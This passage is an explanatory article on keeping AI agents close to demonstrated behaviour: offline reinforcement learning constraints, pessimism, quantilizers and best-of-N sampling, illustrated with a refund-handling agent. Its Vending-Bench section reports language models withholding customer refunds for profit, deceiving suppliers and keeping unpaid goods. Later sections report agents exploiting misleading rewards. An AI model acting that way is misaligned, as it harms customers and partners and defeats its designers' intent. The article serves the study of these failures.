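# What an agent confined to demonstrated behaviour should do in unseen states

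## What it means to confine an agent to demonstrated behaviour

Designers of AI agents often keep an agent's behaviour close to what people, or some other trusted decision-maker, have already demonstrated. The agent can still do better than its examples on average, for instance by choosing the more successful ones more often. Engineers use versions of this approach in robots that learn from recorded human control, and in language models, where fine-tuning often penalises moving away from an earlier model that had only learned to predict text.

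Demonstrations cover only the situations that arose during recording. An agent in use will meet others, where the instruction to stay close to the examples provides little or no guidance. Work on this problem comes from robotics, AI safety theory and offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn a policy for high reward from a fixed log, without trial and error during training.

### The basic terms

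A shop might use an AI agent that learned to decide refund requests from a log of 10,000 staff decisions. If the agent handles 500 requests a day, it will decide as many cases in twenty days as the log contains. Businesses already buy such systems. Amazon Web Services announced new features for its customer-service agents in November 2026, and *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an agent that verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates a return address and issues the refund. It passes the case to a person only if the sum exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgment.

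The *state* is everything the agent can observe when it decides, which here means the customer's message, the order record and the date of purchase. An *action* is one of the things it can do, which here are to refund in full, refund in part, send a replacement or refuse. A *policy*, usually written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to what happens, such as money kept. Training pushes the agent towards policies that collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

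A *demonstration* is a single logged case, consisting of a request and what the staff member did about it. The staff member is the *demonstrator*. The *reference policy* is the policy that the designers keep the agent close to. Nobody can write down the staff's own policy, so the reference policy is usually a model fitted to the log, and the two can differ. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls the staff's own policy the "trusted policy" and the fitted model the "base policy". In that paper, demonstrators count as trusted if they reliably avoid the particular bad outcomes that worry the designers, even if they are wrong about other things.

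The *support* of a policy in some state is the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability. For a log the definition needs a little slack, because logs contain slips. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count an action as supported in state s if its share of the logged actions there exceeds a small threshold ε:

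supp(s) = { a : Pr(a|s) > ε }

Suppose the shop's log contains 400 requests about goods that arrived damaged, similar enough to treat as one state. Staff responded to 310 with a full refund (77.5%), 88 with a replacement (22%) and 2 with a refusal (0.5%). With ε at 1%, the support consists of the full refund and the replacement. With ε at zero, it would also include refusal, and an agent with a reason to refuse could cite the two refusals as precedent.

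### Why designers confine agents

Designers rarely write down everything they want, and whatever the reward omits has no effect on training. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, scores the model on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, several models ran rival machines and were told to make more money than the others. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. Winning did not require withholding refunds, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 and won.

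The goal in that test came from an instruction rather than a training reward, and the customers were simulated, so the test illustrates the gap more than it measures it. The gap remains in newer models. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three models did not collude with one another, but all three deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

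There is also a theoretical argument that the trouble grows with the agent's skill. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Where resources are limited, an agent that optimises only some of the features people care about can, in plausible settings, produce arbitrarily bad outcomes when all those features are measured. An agent that is very good at keeping the shop's money does more damage than a poor one because it finds every customer who will give up if ignored.

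Demonstrations reflect some of what the reward omits. Staff refund a cracked mug, although the refund costs money, because they know the law, want the customer back, or think it fair. Their decisions reflect these reasons even though the log doesn't record them. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) builds a training method on this idea. The method treats the state-action pairs that experts demonstrated as known to be safe, and trains the agent to value them highly without telling it which constraints the experts were obeying.

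An agent confined to demonstrated behaviour gives up the best policies available, including harmless improvements, and inherits the staff's bad habits along with their good ones. Ni and colleagues also object that an action missing from the log isn't necessarily bad, since the log holds no evidence about it. They argue that if the agent will go on learning after deployment, training should leave some probability on such actions, because an action that training has all but eliminated is hard to recover later. This argument is persuasive where a trial costs a few dollars and the shop can reverse it, but much less so where the first mistake is serious, and one must still decide which case applies.

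### Unseen actions and unseen states

With the damaged goods, the constraint works as designers intend. A reward for money kept favours refusal, but staff almost never refused, so requiring the agent to choose within the support excludes refusal. An *unseen action* is one that nobody demonstrated in a state that the demonstrations cover, and most research in offline reinforcement learning has gone into suppressing such actions. The concern is extrapolation error, in which the learner badly misjudges how well an untried action would turn out. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions it has overestimated.

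Now a customer writes that the manufacturer has recalled the fan heater she bought fourteen months ago because it can catch fire, and she asks for her money back. The log has late returns, wrong sizes and broken goods, but no recalls. No staff decision in it resembles this one by any measure of similarity that takes the recall into account, so the request is an *unseen state*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines such out-of-distribution (OOD) states as states not in the dataset. Applied literally to customer emails, that definition would make nearly every request unseen, since few messages are identical.

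The definition of support applies to the heater request but doesn't help the agent choose a response. The request is absent from the log, and as Ni and colleagues note, the set of supported actions is empty for such a state. The effect depends on how the designers wrote the constraint. If it allows only demonstrated actions, it rules out every response, including both a refund and a refusal. If it is a penalty averaged over the states in the log during training, as is common, the heater request adds no term to the average, so the constraint allows any response.

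The trained network still produces an action in an unseen state, because it turns any input into probabilities over the four actions, and these add up to one. Training adjusted the probabilities only on logged states, so for the heater they depend on whatever features the request shares with logged ones. The network may put 90% on refusal if the fourteen months have the most influence, because staff refused most late returns, or it may refund at once if the word "fire" does. Mao and colleagues call behaviour in such states "uncontrolled", which is fair if the word isn't taken to mean "bad". A language model whose general training covered product recalls might handle the heater sensibly, but the shop would have no grounds in its own log for expecting that.

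The right action may also be none of the four. A careful employee would first tell the customer to unplug the heater, and might tell her not to post it back.

If a fitted reference policy replaces the raw log, the agent can follow the instruction to "stay close to the reference policy" even in unseen states, because the fitted model assigns probabilities there. But the instruction doesn't reliably restrict what the agent does. Cohen and colleagues point out that an ideal imitator has to remain unsure in novel settings. It lacks the evidence to rule out many actions that the demonstrator would never take, so it must give them meaningful probability. Every member of staff might regard refusing the heater refund as unthinkable, and a model fitted to their decisions might still assign refusal a probability of one third. An agent that gains by refusing can then refuse while staying close to its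 reference.

Some designers handle unseen states through *pessimism*, which means treating whatever the data leave uncertain as though it were bad or forbidden. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* aims to keep the estimated value of actions in undemonstrated states below that of demonstrated ones. It does so only in expectation, and some undemonstrated state-action pairs can still end up with higher values than the lowest-valued demonstrated step. Low values give an agent a reason to stay out of unseen states, which is useful for a robot that can choose its path, but they help less once the agent is in such a state. The shop cannot avoid the state because the email has already arrived, and lowering the values of all four responses to the heater by the same amount doesn't change their ranking.

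### How agents reach unseen states

Mao and colleagues formally define the problem as one where the learned policy has a nonzero probability of reaching some state in the test environment that has zero probability in the log. They list three ways this happens.

One source of unseen states is the agent's own departures from the data. A constraint in training is seldom perfect, so the agent sometimes takes an unseen action, which can lead to a state that the demonstrators never had to deal with. If the refund agent refuses a damaged-goods claim that staff would have paid, the customer may open a dispute through her bank. The log has no such dispute because staff never provoked one. The problem is worse for robots, because a robot that copies demonstrations acts on states that its own earlier actions produced. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes how small copying errors compound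 until the robot reaches a state the demonstrations never covered. Its behaviour there is untrained, which tends to take it even further from the demonstrations. Refund requests are less prone to this, since a mistake with one customer does little to change what the next one writes.

Another cause is chance in the environment. The episode may begin in a state the log does not cover, or a familiar action in a familiar state may have a rare result. An agent that copied the staff without error would still meet such states. The heater is an example if recalls are an ordinary hazard of selling appliances and the log happened to miss them. More data helps, but only up to a point. Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still find unprecedented road conditions all the time.

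The last cause is disturbance from outside, such as wind or human interference, the examples Mao and colleagues give. In the shop it might be a fault in the payment system that leaves orders half recorded. The cause matters in practice because a remedy built for one may not work for another. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* notes that the existing remedies it reviews all assume the robot's own error produced the unseen state. Its robot must also avoid obstacles in a space it shares with people, so its developers trained the recovery component on states from real avoidance movements.

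Ni and colleagues distinguish a further case, in which the world changes after the recording ends. If the shop began selling electrical goods only last month, even the most careful sampling of its old decisions would not have found a recall.

### What the designer has to decide

Before the heater email arrives, the shop's designers have to choose how to constrain the agent. They can restrict it to actions that the log supports, have it sample from the better actions among those staff would take, as a quantilizer does, or let it pursue reward but penalize it for departing from the reference policy. They also need to know how much the 10,000 decisions must cover for any of these to work, and whether it matters more that they cover what staff usually did or what a good agent would need to do.

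The agent then has to notice that the heater is different. A refund limit like those Amazon's customers set would not catch it, because a fan heater is cheap. A rule to hand over cases that need human judgment works only if the agent has some way to recognise them.

If the agent does notice that no demonstration applies, it needs a *fallback*, something else to do. It could act on the nearest demonstrations, perhaps those about dangerous faults, if it can tell which similarities matter. It could try to get back to a situation the log does cover, or stop. Or it could refer the case to a member of staff, though how much staff time this takes depends on how many of the 500 daily requests it refers. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, lists similar options for robots whose plans have failed: recovery, safe termination or assistance. The safest option depends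 on the setting, since a refund agent can leave an email unanswered overnight but a car on a motorway cannot simply halt. The designers have to choose the fallback in advance and test it on requests that the log does not cover.

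## Constraining a policy learned from logged data

The shop's designers could train the refund agent to maximize reward without the constraint, using only the log. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning tried this early on, and the way it failed explains the design of most later methods.

### How an unconstrained learner goes wrong

Many of these methods learn a value function, Q(s,a). It estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts on its policy from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, say 0.9. The log supplies steps in which some action a in state s earned a reward r and led to a new state s′. For each of them, training moves Q(s,a) towards a target:

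r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), taking the maximum over every action a′ available in s′

The reward and the new state come from the log. The maximum, however, also covers actions that nobody took in s′.

Suppose s′ offers two actions. The demonstrators always took the first, which is worth 1, and the network has learned that value. The second is worth −5, but the network, which outputs a value for any input, estimates it at 3. The logged data can't correct this estimate because the demonstrators never took the second action. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) coined the term "extrapolation error" for such misjudgements. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate takes the second and gets −5 instead of 1.

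The error then spreads to actions that people did demonstrate. Suppose that one step earlier the agent chooses between two demonstrated actions. One earns nothing at once and leads to s′, and the other is worth 1.5. The action leading to s′ should be worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent should avoid it. Training uses the false 3 and arrives at 2.7. The agent therefore heads for s′, takes the unseen action there, and ends up with 0.9 × −5 = −4.5. One step further back, the false value is still 2.43. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express this as a bound on the error after k rounds of updates:

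error_k(s,a) ≤ new error_k(s,a) + γ · max over a′ of the expected error_(k−1)(s′,a′)

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try the overestimated action, receive a reward of −5 and lower its estimate. An agent learning offline can't make this correction because it can't try the action. Fujimoto and colleagues showed the effect on a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on identical data, but only one of the agents had chosen the actions in that data. The other did much worse in every trial. When they trained an agent on a million steps from an expert, it soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

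More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. Kumar and colleagues enlarged an expert dataset and still got bad policies with very high value estimates. Unconstrained learning often did well on data from a policy that acted at random, even though that policy performs much worse than an expert. Random data include every action, so the learner doesn't have to guess the value of actions missing from the data, whereas expert data rarely show what happens after a mistake.

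In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) sorts the remedies by whether they constrain the policy, the value function or the model of the environment. The methods that defined these groups date from 2018 to 2021, and current methods still build on them.

### Constraining the policy

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which limits the actions the agent may consider. A generative model fitted to the log generates candidate actions for each state that resemble the demonstrated ones. The agent draws n candidates, another network adjusts each by at most Φ, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q. BCQ reduces to imitating the log when n = 1 and no adjustment is allowed, and to the unconstrained learner when n is very large and Φ spans the whole range of actions. In the two-action case, the model should never generate the unseen action,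 so the false 3 does no harm.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, got similar results by adding a single term to TD3, a standard algorithm. Their method, TD3+BC, picks the policy that maximises the average over the log of

λ · Q(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action and λ sets how much value counts. Code the demonstrated action as 0 and the unseen one as 1, and suppose the agent must choose between them. The demonstrated action scores λ, and the unseen one scores 3λ − 1. The agent stays with the demonstration only if λ is below one half. A penalty of this kind makes it costly to leave the log without forbidding it, so a big enough overestimate will outweigh it.

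Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, ran TD3+BC with different strengths of anchoring to the log. They used nine simulated locomotion tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which an expert scores about 100. The average score was 66.6 with strong anchoring, 41.9 with intermediate anchoring and 19.3 with weak anchoring. They then trained a chain of four policies, anchoring the first to the log and each later one to the policy before it. The chain scored 79.9 with intermediate anchoring but only 41.4 with weak anchoring. The chain leaves more room for error in choosing the strength, which is valuable because designers working offline can't tune it by trial and error.

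Choi and colleagues also show that the squared term in effect pulls the policy towards the average logged action in each state. If half the demonstrators steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the average action is to steer straight at it.

### Matching the distribution or staying within its support

A *distribution constraint* keeps the agent's probability for each action close to the demonstrators'. A *support constraint* requires only that the agent choose actions the demonstrators had some chance of taking, and lets it choose freely among them. Suppose staff picked at random among ten responses, one of which was excellent. An agent that matches them gives the excellent response a tenth of the time, while an agent under a support constraint can give it every time.

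Kumar and colleagues designed BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) to approximate a support constraint. BEAR trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest of their estimates. It then maximises value while keeping the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the gap between samples of the policy's actions and the logged ones, below 0.05. With only a few samples per state, MMD depends more on which actions occur than on how often. On random data, BEAR beat the average return in the dataset while BCQ did poorly, and they attribute BCQ's poor results to its closeness to the demonstrators' action frequencies. When they replaced MMD with KL divergence, which compares probabilities, the method still did well on near-optimal data but worse on medium-quality data.

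These tests assume that the reward is right. If it isn't, how often the demonstrators chose each action may reflect something the reward leaves out. Staff sent replacements for 22% of the damaged goods. Suppose replacements are cheaper than refunds, and staff sent them only to customers who sounded willing to wait. A support constraint would let the agent send everyone a replacement, because replacements are within the support. A distribution constraint would keep replacements near 22%, but the agent might still send them to the wrong customers.

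A support constraint is therefore the better choice when the demonstrators vary in skill, the designers trust the reward, and the log has enough examples of each permitted action to estimate its value. Matching the distribution is better when the demonstrators are good and the reward is incomplete. Many designers confine an agent because they distrust the reward, and they should be wary of choosing a support constraint based on benchmark scores.

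### Changing the value estimates

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the choice of action alone and lowers the estimates that would mislead it. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual loss, so that training minimises

α · [average Q of the actions the policy favours − average Q of the logged actions] + ½ · (squared error against the usual target)

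Both averages run over logged states. One common version replaces the average for favoured actions with the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the Q-values in a state. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the largest Q-value dominates that sum, so the penalty mainly lowers the value of whichever action looks best.

The demonstrated action has an estimate of 1 and the unseen action has an estimate of 3, so the unseen action's share of the downward push is e³/(e¹ + e³) = 0.88 and the demonstrated action's is 0.12. The logged-action term also pushes the demonstrated value up with a weight of 1, which leaves a net upward push of 0.88. The squared error pulls the demonstrated value back towards 1, because the log contains evidence for it. The log has no evidence about the unseen action, so the squared error doesn't counter the push on its value. With a large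 enough α, that value falls below 1 and the agent takes the demonstrated action. CQL reaches this choice without learning that the unseen action is worth −5, and it would have lowered the estimate for an action worth 10 in the same way.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the value of unseen actions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) replace the maximum in the target with a state value V(s′), learned only from logged actions. Ordinary squared error would make V the average value of those actions, but IQL weights the squared error by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below it. If the log holds two actions equally often, worth 0 and 1, then V is 0.5 at τ = 0.5 and 0.9 at τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 1, the value of the best logged action.

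IQL gets its policy by imitating the logged actions with weights of exp(β(Q − V)), where β sets how strongly the policy favours actions that did better than usual. Because V carries value back over many steps, the agent can also join the good part of one demonstration to the good part of another. Simple weighted imitation does poorly on tasks that require this.

### Pessimistic models

Some methods learn a model that predicts the next state, then train the policy inside it. This creates a new danger that the policy can exploit the model's mistakes. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair counts as known only if the algorithm can guarantee that the model's prediction is within a set distance of the truth. Every unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent stays permanently and receives a reward of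 −κ at each step.

With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, staying in HALT forever is worth −10, which discounts to −9 one step earlier. Ignoring any immediate reward, the unseen action in the two-action case is therefore worth about −9, so the agent takes the demonstrated action. HALT exists only during training. A deployed MOReL agent does not stop when it meets an unknown state, because the method gives it no action for stopping.

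Other methods soften or vary the rule. MOPO, from the same period, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this with MOReL's sharp cut-off. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the cut-off but ends the simulated episode with zero reward, where MOReL often adds a large negative one. Ending with zero reward deters an agent only if it could otherwise expect a positive total. If a shop gave its agent a negative reward for each refund, ending the episode would score higher than paying one, so the designers would first have to shift the rewards upward.

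PessORL, from Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, extends CQL's penalty from unseen actions to unseen states. It trains several models of the environment and treats a state as probably unseen where their predictions disagree. The loss then includes an extra term:

ε · [average Q at probably unseen states − average Q at logged states]

Here ε is a weight. Minimising the term makes unfamiliar states look worse than familiar ones, which should draw the agent back towards states in the log. State-correction methods such as SCAS, by Mao and colleagues, more directly train the agent to return.

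### Support constraints in 2026

In *LASER* (October 2026), Zhang, So and colleagues revisit whether to constrain a policy to the demonstrators' action distribution or only to its support. They argue that a KL penalty can keep a policy too close to the demonstrators, while distances such as MMD, which BEAR used, can still allow unseen actions.

LASER builds the limit into how the policy produces actions. It uses the log to fit a decoder, which maps a state and any point inside a ball to an action. Decoding points drawn uniformly from the ball reproduces the demonstrators' mix of actions. The policy then learns which points to choose. It can favour some points arbitrarily strongly, but it can output only actions that the decoder can produce.

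Zhang and colleagues found that, in a simple navigation task, a policy confined to the support of the data still got stuck at a wall because the value function had a false peak there. Maximising estimated value can exploit errors in the estimates even among demonstrated actions. LASER therefore also rewards the policy for varying its actions, which spreads them beyond a single peak and smooths the value estimates.

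Zhang and colleagues tested LASER in 40 settings from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated movement and manipulation, and kept the method-specific hyperparameters the same throughout. LASER reached at least 95% of the best mean success rate in 34 of them. LASER and ReFORM, another support-constrained method, performed best on the noisy datasets, which fits the earlier finding that support constraints suit uneven data. But Zhang and colleagues warn that logs may contain unsafe actions and that the decoder can make mistakes.

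### What the constraints do in an unseen state

BEAR's limit, TD3+BC's squared distance, CQL's penalty and IQL's weighted imitation are all averages over logged states, so none of them has a term for an unseen state such as the recalled fan heater. An average also constrains individual logged states only loosely. A policy that matched the demonstrators exactly in 95% of logged states could depart from them by an MMD of 1 in the rest and still meet BEAR's limit of 0.05. Kumar and colleagues note in the CQL paper that training never evaluates Q at an unseen state, so such states do not corrupt the value estimates, but the policy may still encounter them once it is in use.

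BCQ and LASER look more promising because they filter actions each time the agent chooses one, in any state. But their filters were trained only on logged states, so, like any other model fitted to the log, they could still allow refusal in the heater case. BCQ's formal guarantee of performing at least as well as the demonstrators covers only a simplified version of the method, in a deterministic environment, when the agent starts from a state in the log.

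There is some evidence that unseen states cause trouble in practice. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy for ten episodes and found that the worst episode often scored far below the average. This happened with every offline algorithm they tested, but much less with online TD3. TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state, so random choices by the policy could not explain its uneven results. They suspected that the policies generalised poorly to states missing from the data, but did not test this separately.

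The pessimistic models do take account of the unknown, but what they teach is avoidance. Kidambi and colleagues bound how far MOReL's policy can fall short of the best possible one. Apart from errors that shrink with more data and computation, the bound contains

2R_max/(1 − γ) · E[γ^T]

where R_max is the largest possible reward and T is the number of steps before the best policy first meets an unknown pair. If that takes 50 steps and γ is 0.9, the factor γ^T is about 0.005 and the guarantee is useful. If the agent starts with the heater request, T is 0 and the factor is 1. The term then equals the whole gap between the best and worst possible totals, so the guarantee is empty.

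In the model, all four responses to the heater lead to HALT, so their later consequences are identical. They could differ only in immediate reward, and if that reward is the money kept, refusal gets the highest reward.

PessORL has a similar gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data contain no information about rewards in unseen states. Their policy update also draws its states from the log, so the agent gets no training in how to act in unfamiliar states.

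A policy trained to avoid states outside the log can still reach them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*, examined this in a simulated hopping robot. Two earlier methods, MOPO and MOBILE, produced simulated data that matched the log well, but their policies still reached states outside it in the real environment. Zhou and colleagues' method also penalises differences between how the policy behaves in the model and in the real environment, and in their comparison its policy no longer reached those states. The method does not cover outside disturbances.

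## Quantilizers: sampling from the better demonstrated actions

Quantilizers guard against a reward that leaves out something important, whereas BCQ and CQL guard against errors in value estimates. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarises. A quantilizer pursues an imperfect goal only by choosing at random among the better actions that a person might have taken anyway.

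### How a quantilizer chooses

Let D(a) be the probability that the reference policy gives to action a in the current state. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated utility and works down the ranking until their probabilities add up to q, counting only as much of the last action's probability as it needs to reach q. It discards the rest and divides the probabilities it kept by q so that they add up to one. With q = 1 the agent imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it always picks the highest-ranked action with nonzero probability under that policy.

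In the earlier damaged-goods example, staff gave full refunds for 77.5% of claims, sent replacements for 22% and refused 0.5%. Suppose the item sells for $40 and the agent ranks its options by money kept, which is $40 for a refusal, $15 for a replacement and nothing for a full refund. At q = 0.1, the top tenth of staff actions under this ranking contains all the refusals (0.5 percentage points) and 9.5 points of replacements. Dividing these shares by 0.1 shows that the agent refuses 5% of the time and sends a replacement 95% of the time. It never gives a full refund, and it refuses ten times as often as staff did.

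A tenfold increase is the most that q = 0.1 permits. A quantilizer either discards probability or divides it by q, so its own probabilities Q(a) satisfy

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If staff take some action once in 1,000 cases, the agent takes it at most once in 100. The same limit applies to harm. Let h(a), which is never negative, be a cost that the utility estimate leaves out. Then

E_Q[h] = Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·h(a) = E_D[h]/q

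The designers don't need to know what the cost is or which actions cause it. If each refusal costs the shop $200 in bank disputes and lost business, staff cause an average of $1 in hidden costs per request, and the agent causes $10.

The guarantee depends on how safe the reference policy is. If staff make 500 decisions a day and cause a disaster once in a million decisions, they cause one about every five and a half years. At the same rate of decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one every twenty days.

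### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into an explicit reward U, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which they left out. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if the average implicit reward under D is at least −k. In other words, teachers may forget to mention something that matters, but their own behaviour must mostly respect it. If I is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least

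E_Q[U] − k/q

With k = $1, the damaged-goods example gives these figures per request:

| q | Full refund | Replacement | Refusal | Money kept | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 77.5% | 22% | 0.5% | $3.50 | $2.50 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 44% | 1% | $7.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.225 | 0% | 97.8% | 2.2% | $15.56 | $11.11 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 95% | 5% | $16.25 | $6.25 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 50% | 50% | $27.50 | −$72.50 |

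The best guarantee comes at q = 0.225, where the agent has dropped full refunds but still includes every replacement. At lower values of q, it gains a little money by refusing more often, but the allowance for hidden loss grows much faster. Quantilizing works well here because replacements are common and much cheaper than refunds. Without a common, cheaper option like this, imitation may be as good.

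Taylor proved that no strategy can improve on this guarantee, and Carey restates the proof. Any strategy that uses only demonstrated actions has some action whose probability it raises the most, by a factor of 1/q. In the worst case, all the hidden loss comes from that action, and the average loss under D is k. The demonstrations are still k-adequate, but the strategy's expected loss is k/q. A quantilizer with the same q has the same worst-case loss. It also gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, so its explicit reward is at least as high.

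The proof also shows why the agent samples at random. If staff chose the action at the 99th percentile once in 1,000 cases, an agent that always took it would make it 1,000 times as likely. The agent could also skip the very top and sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles. This makes sense if the designers have reason to think that hidden losses concentrate at the top. Otherwise it gives up utility for no benefit, since the losses may lie anywhere in the remaining band.

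The theorem's second part matters more for an agent in a state its demonstrations don't cover. If a strategy gives any probability to an action with D(a) = 0, its worst-case performance has no lower bound. For example, staff never offered a partial refund for damaged goods. Suppose a partial refund carries a hidden loss of m dollars and no other action carries any. The average hidden loss in the demonstrations is zero whatever m is, so the demonstrations count as adequate. An agent that offers a partial refund once in a million requests loses an average of m/1,000,000 dollars per request, and m has no upper limit.

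Carey points out that this affects many methods that mix imitation with optimisation. When actions vary continuously, like the torque of a motor, each exact action has probability zero. Any method that settles on a single action, such as TD3+BC, therefore has no worst-case guarantee, even if its objective rewards closeness to the demonstrations.

### When imitation or optimisation is better

The guarantee in the table assumes that the implicit reward is never positive. If it can be as high as c, Carey shows that the guarantee becomes

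E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)·c/q

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because k-adequacy limits only the average. Staff might earn unrecorded goodwill with most of their refunds and cause large unrecorded losses with a few other decisions, so that the two nearly cancel in the average. A quantilizer could then lose the goodwill and multiply the losses. With the figures above, quantilizing has a better guarantee than imitation only if c is below $2.50. Replacing or refunding a cracked mug could easily earn more goodwill than that, so on a worst-case view the shop might do better to copy its staff. MIRI's summary notes a similar weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

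Carey also considers hidden rewards that can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c. The best guarantee is then the higher of max U − c, from pure optimisation, and E_D[U] − k, from pure imitation. If no action can do more than $30 of hidden harm, an optimiser that refuses every claim is guaranteed at least $10 per request, compared with $2.50 for imitation. If the hidden harm can reach $200, optimisation guarantees only −$160 and imitation is better. If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

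Quantilizing therefore suits tasks where people already do well, the unrecorded effects are mostly harmful, and a modest improvement is enough. Designers have to judge whether a task meets these conditions from their own knowledge of it, because the log doesn't record the implicit reward.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading explicit reward. In Mountain Car, the agent earned reward for being further to the right, but the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward at the ankle, but its true score depended on staying up and moving forward. In Video Pinball, the explicit reward was the game score, and the true score was the game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely.

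The demonstrations were 901 recordings of people playing Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked whole recordings by explicit reward and trained a network to imitate the top fraction q.

Ordinary reinforcement learning agents exploited the explicit reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers had higher true scores than these agents in every task, but they rarely improved on imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in Hopper, while those with larger q gained little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract is more favourable than these results, as it reports that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks.

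In theory, Video Pinball should have suited quantilizers best, since it was the only task where the implicit reward had an upper limit. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only samples from the demonstrators' distribution and that the trained networks only approximated the top fraction. A shortage of data may also have contributed, since the top 1% of recordings is about 38 in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

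### Recent evidence from best-of-N sampling

The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns best-of-N sampling, which is common with language models. The model draws N responses from the reference policy, and a learned scorer picks the best. A response can be picked only if it is among the N draws, so its probability rises at most N-fold. So best-of-N with N = 10 has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

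However, best-of-N sampling selects lower-ranked responses on average than a quantilizer with the same limit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the selected response by its quantile u among the reference policy's responses, ranked by score. The density of u is N·u^(N−1), which reaches N only at u = 1. With N = 10, the average selected response is at about the 91st percentile, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer.

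Gui and colleagues show that the effect of stronger selection depends on the scorer's errors. If the errors are independent of true quality and follow a Gaussian distribution, more draws keep helping. If extreme errors are more common than in a Gaussian, the highest scores start to reflect error more than quality, and the benefit of selection eventually disappears. Selection can even do worse than a random draw if the errors vary most among the worst responses.

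Gui and colleagues found few such failures on real responses. They examined 65 combinations of task and scorer, with 32 responses per prompt, and all the failures occurred in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, one scorer saw the answers without the questions. Its accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points by N = 256. The drop was no longer significant when they masked the question but kept the usual format, so an unfamiliar input format may have been the main cause.

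Theoretical results on best-of-N also support moderate selection. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate (how often a judge prefers the selected response to one from the reference model). Selection with a very large N still exploits the scorer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases where the shortfall in true reward grows with the square root of N.

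Gui and colleagues show how to choose a cap on N, but their method requires responses whose true quality is known. A pool of 32 responses also gives no assurance about N above 32. The shop could check its agent this way on damaged goods, but it has no such data on recalled heaters.

### Single actions and whole policies

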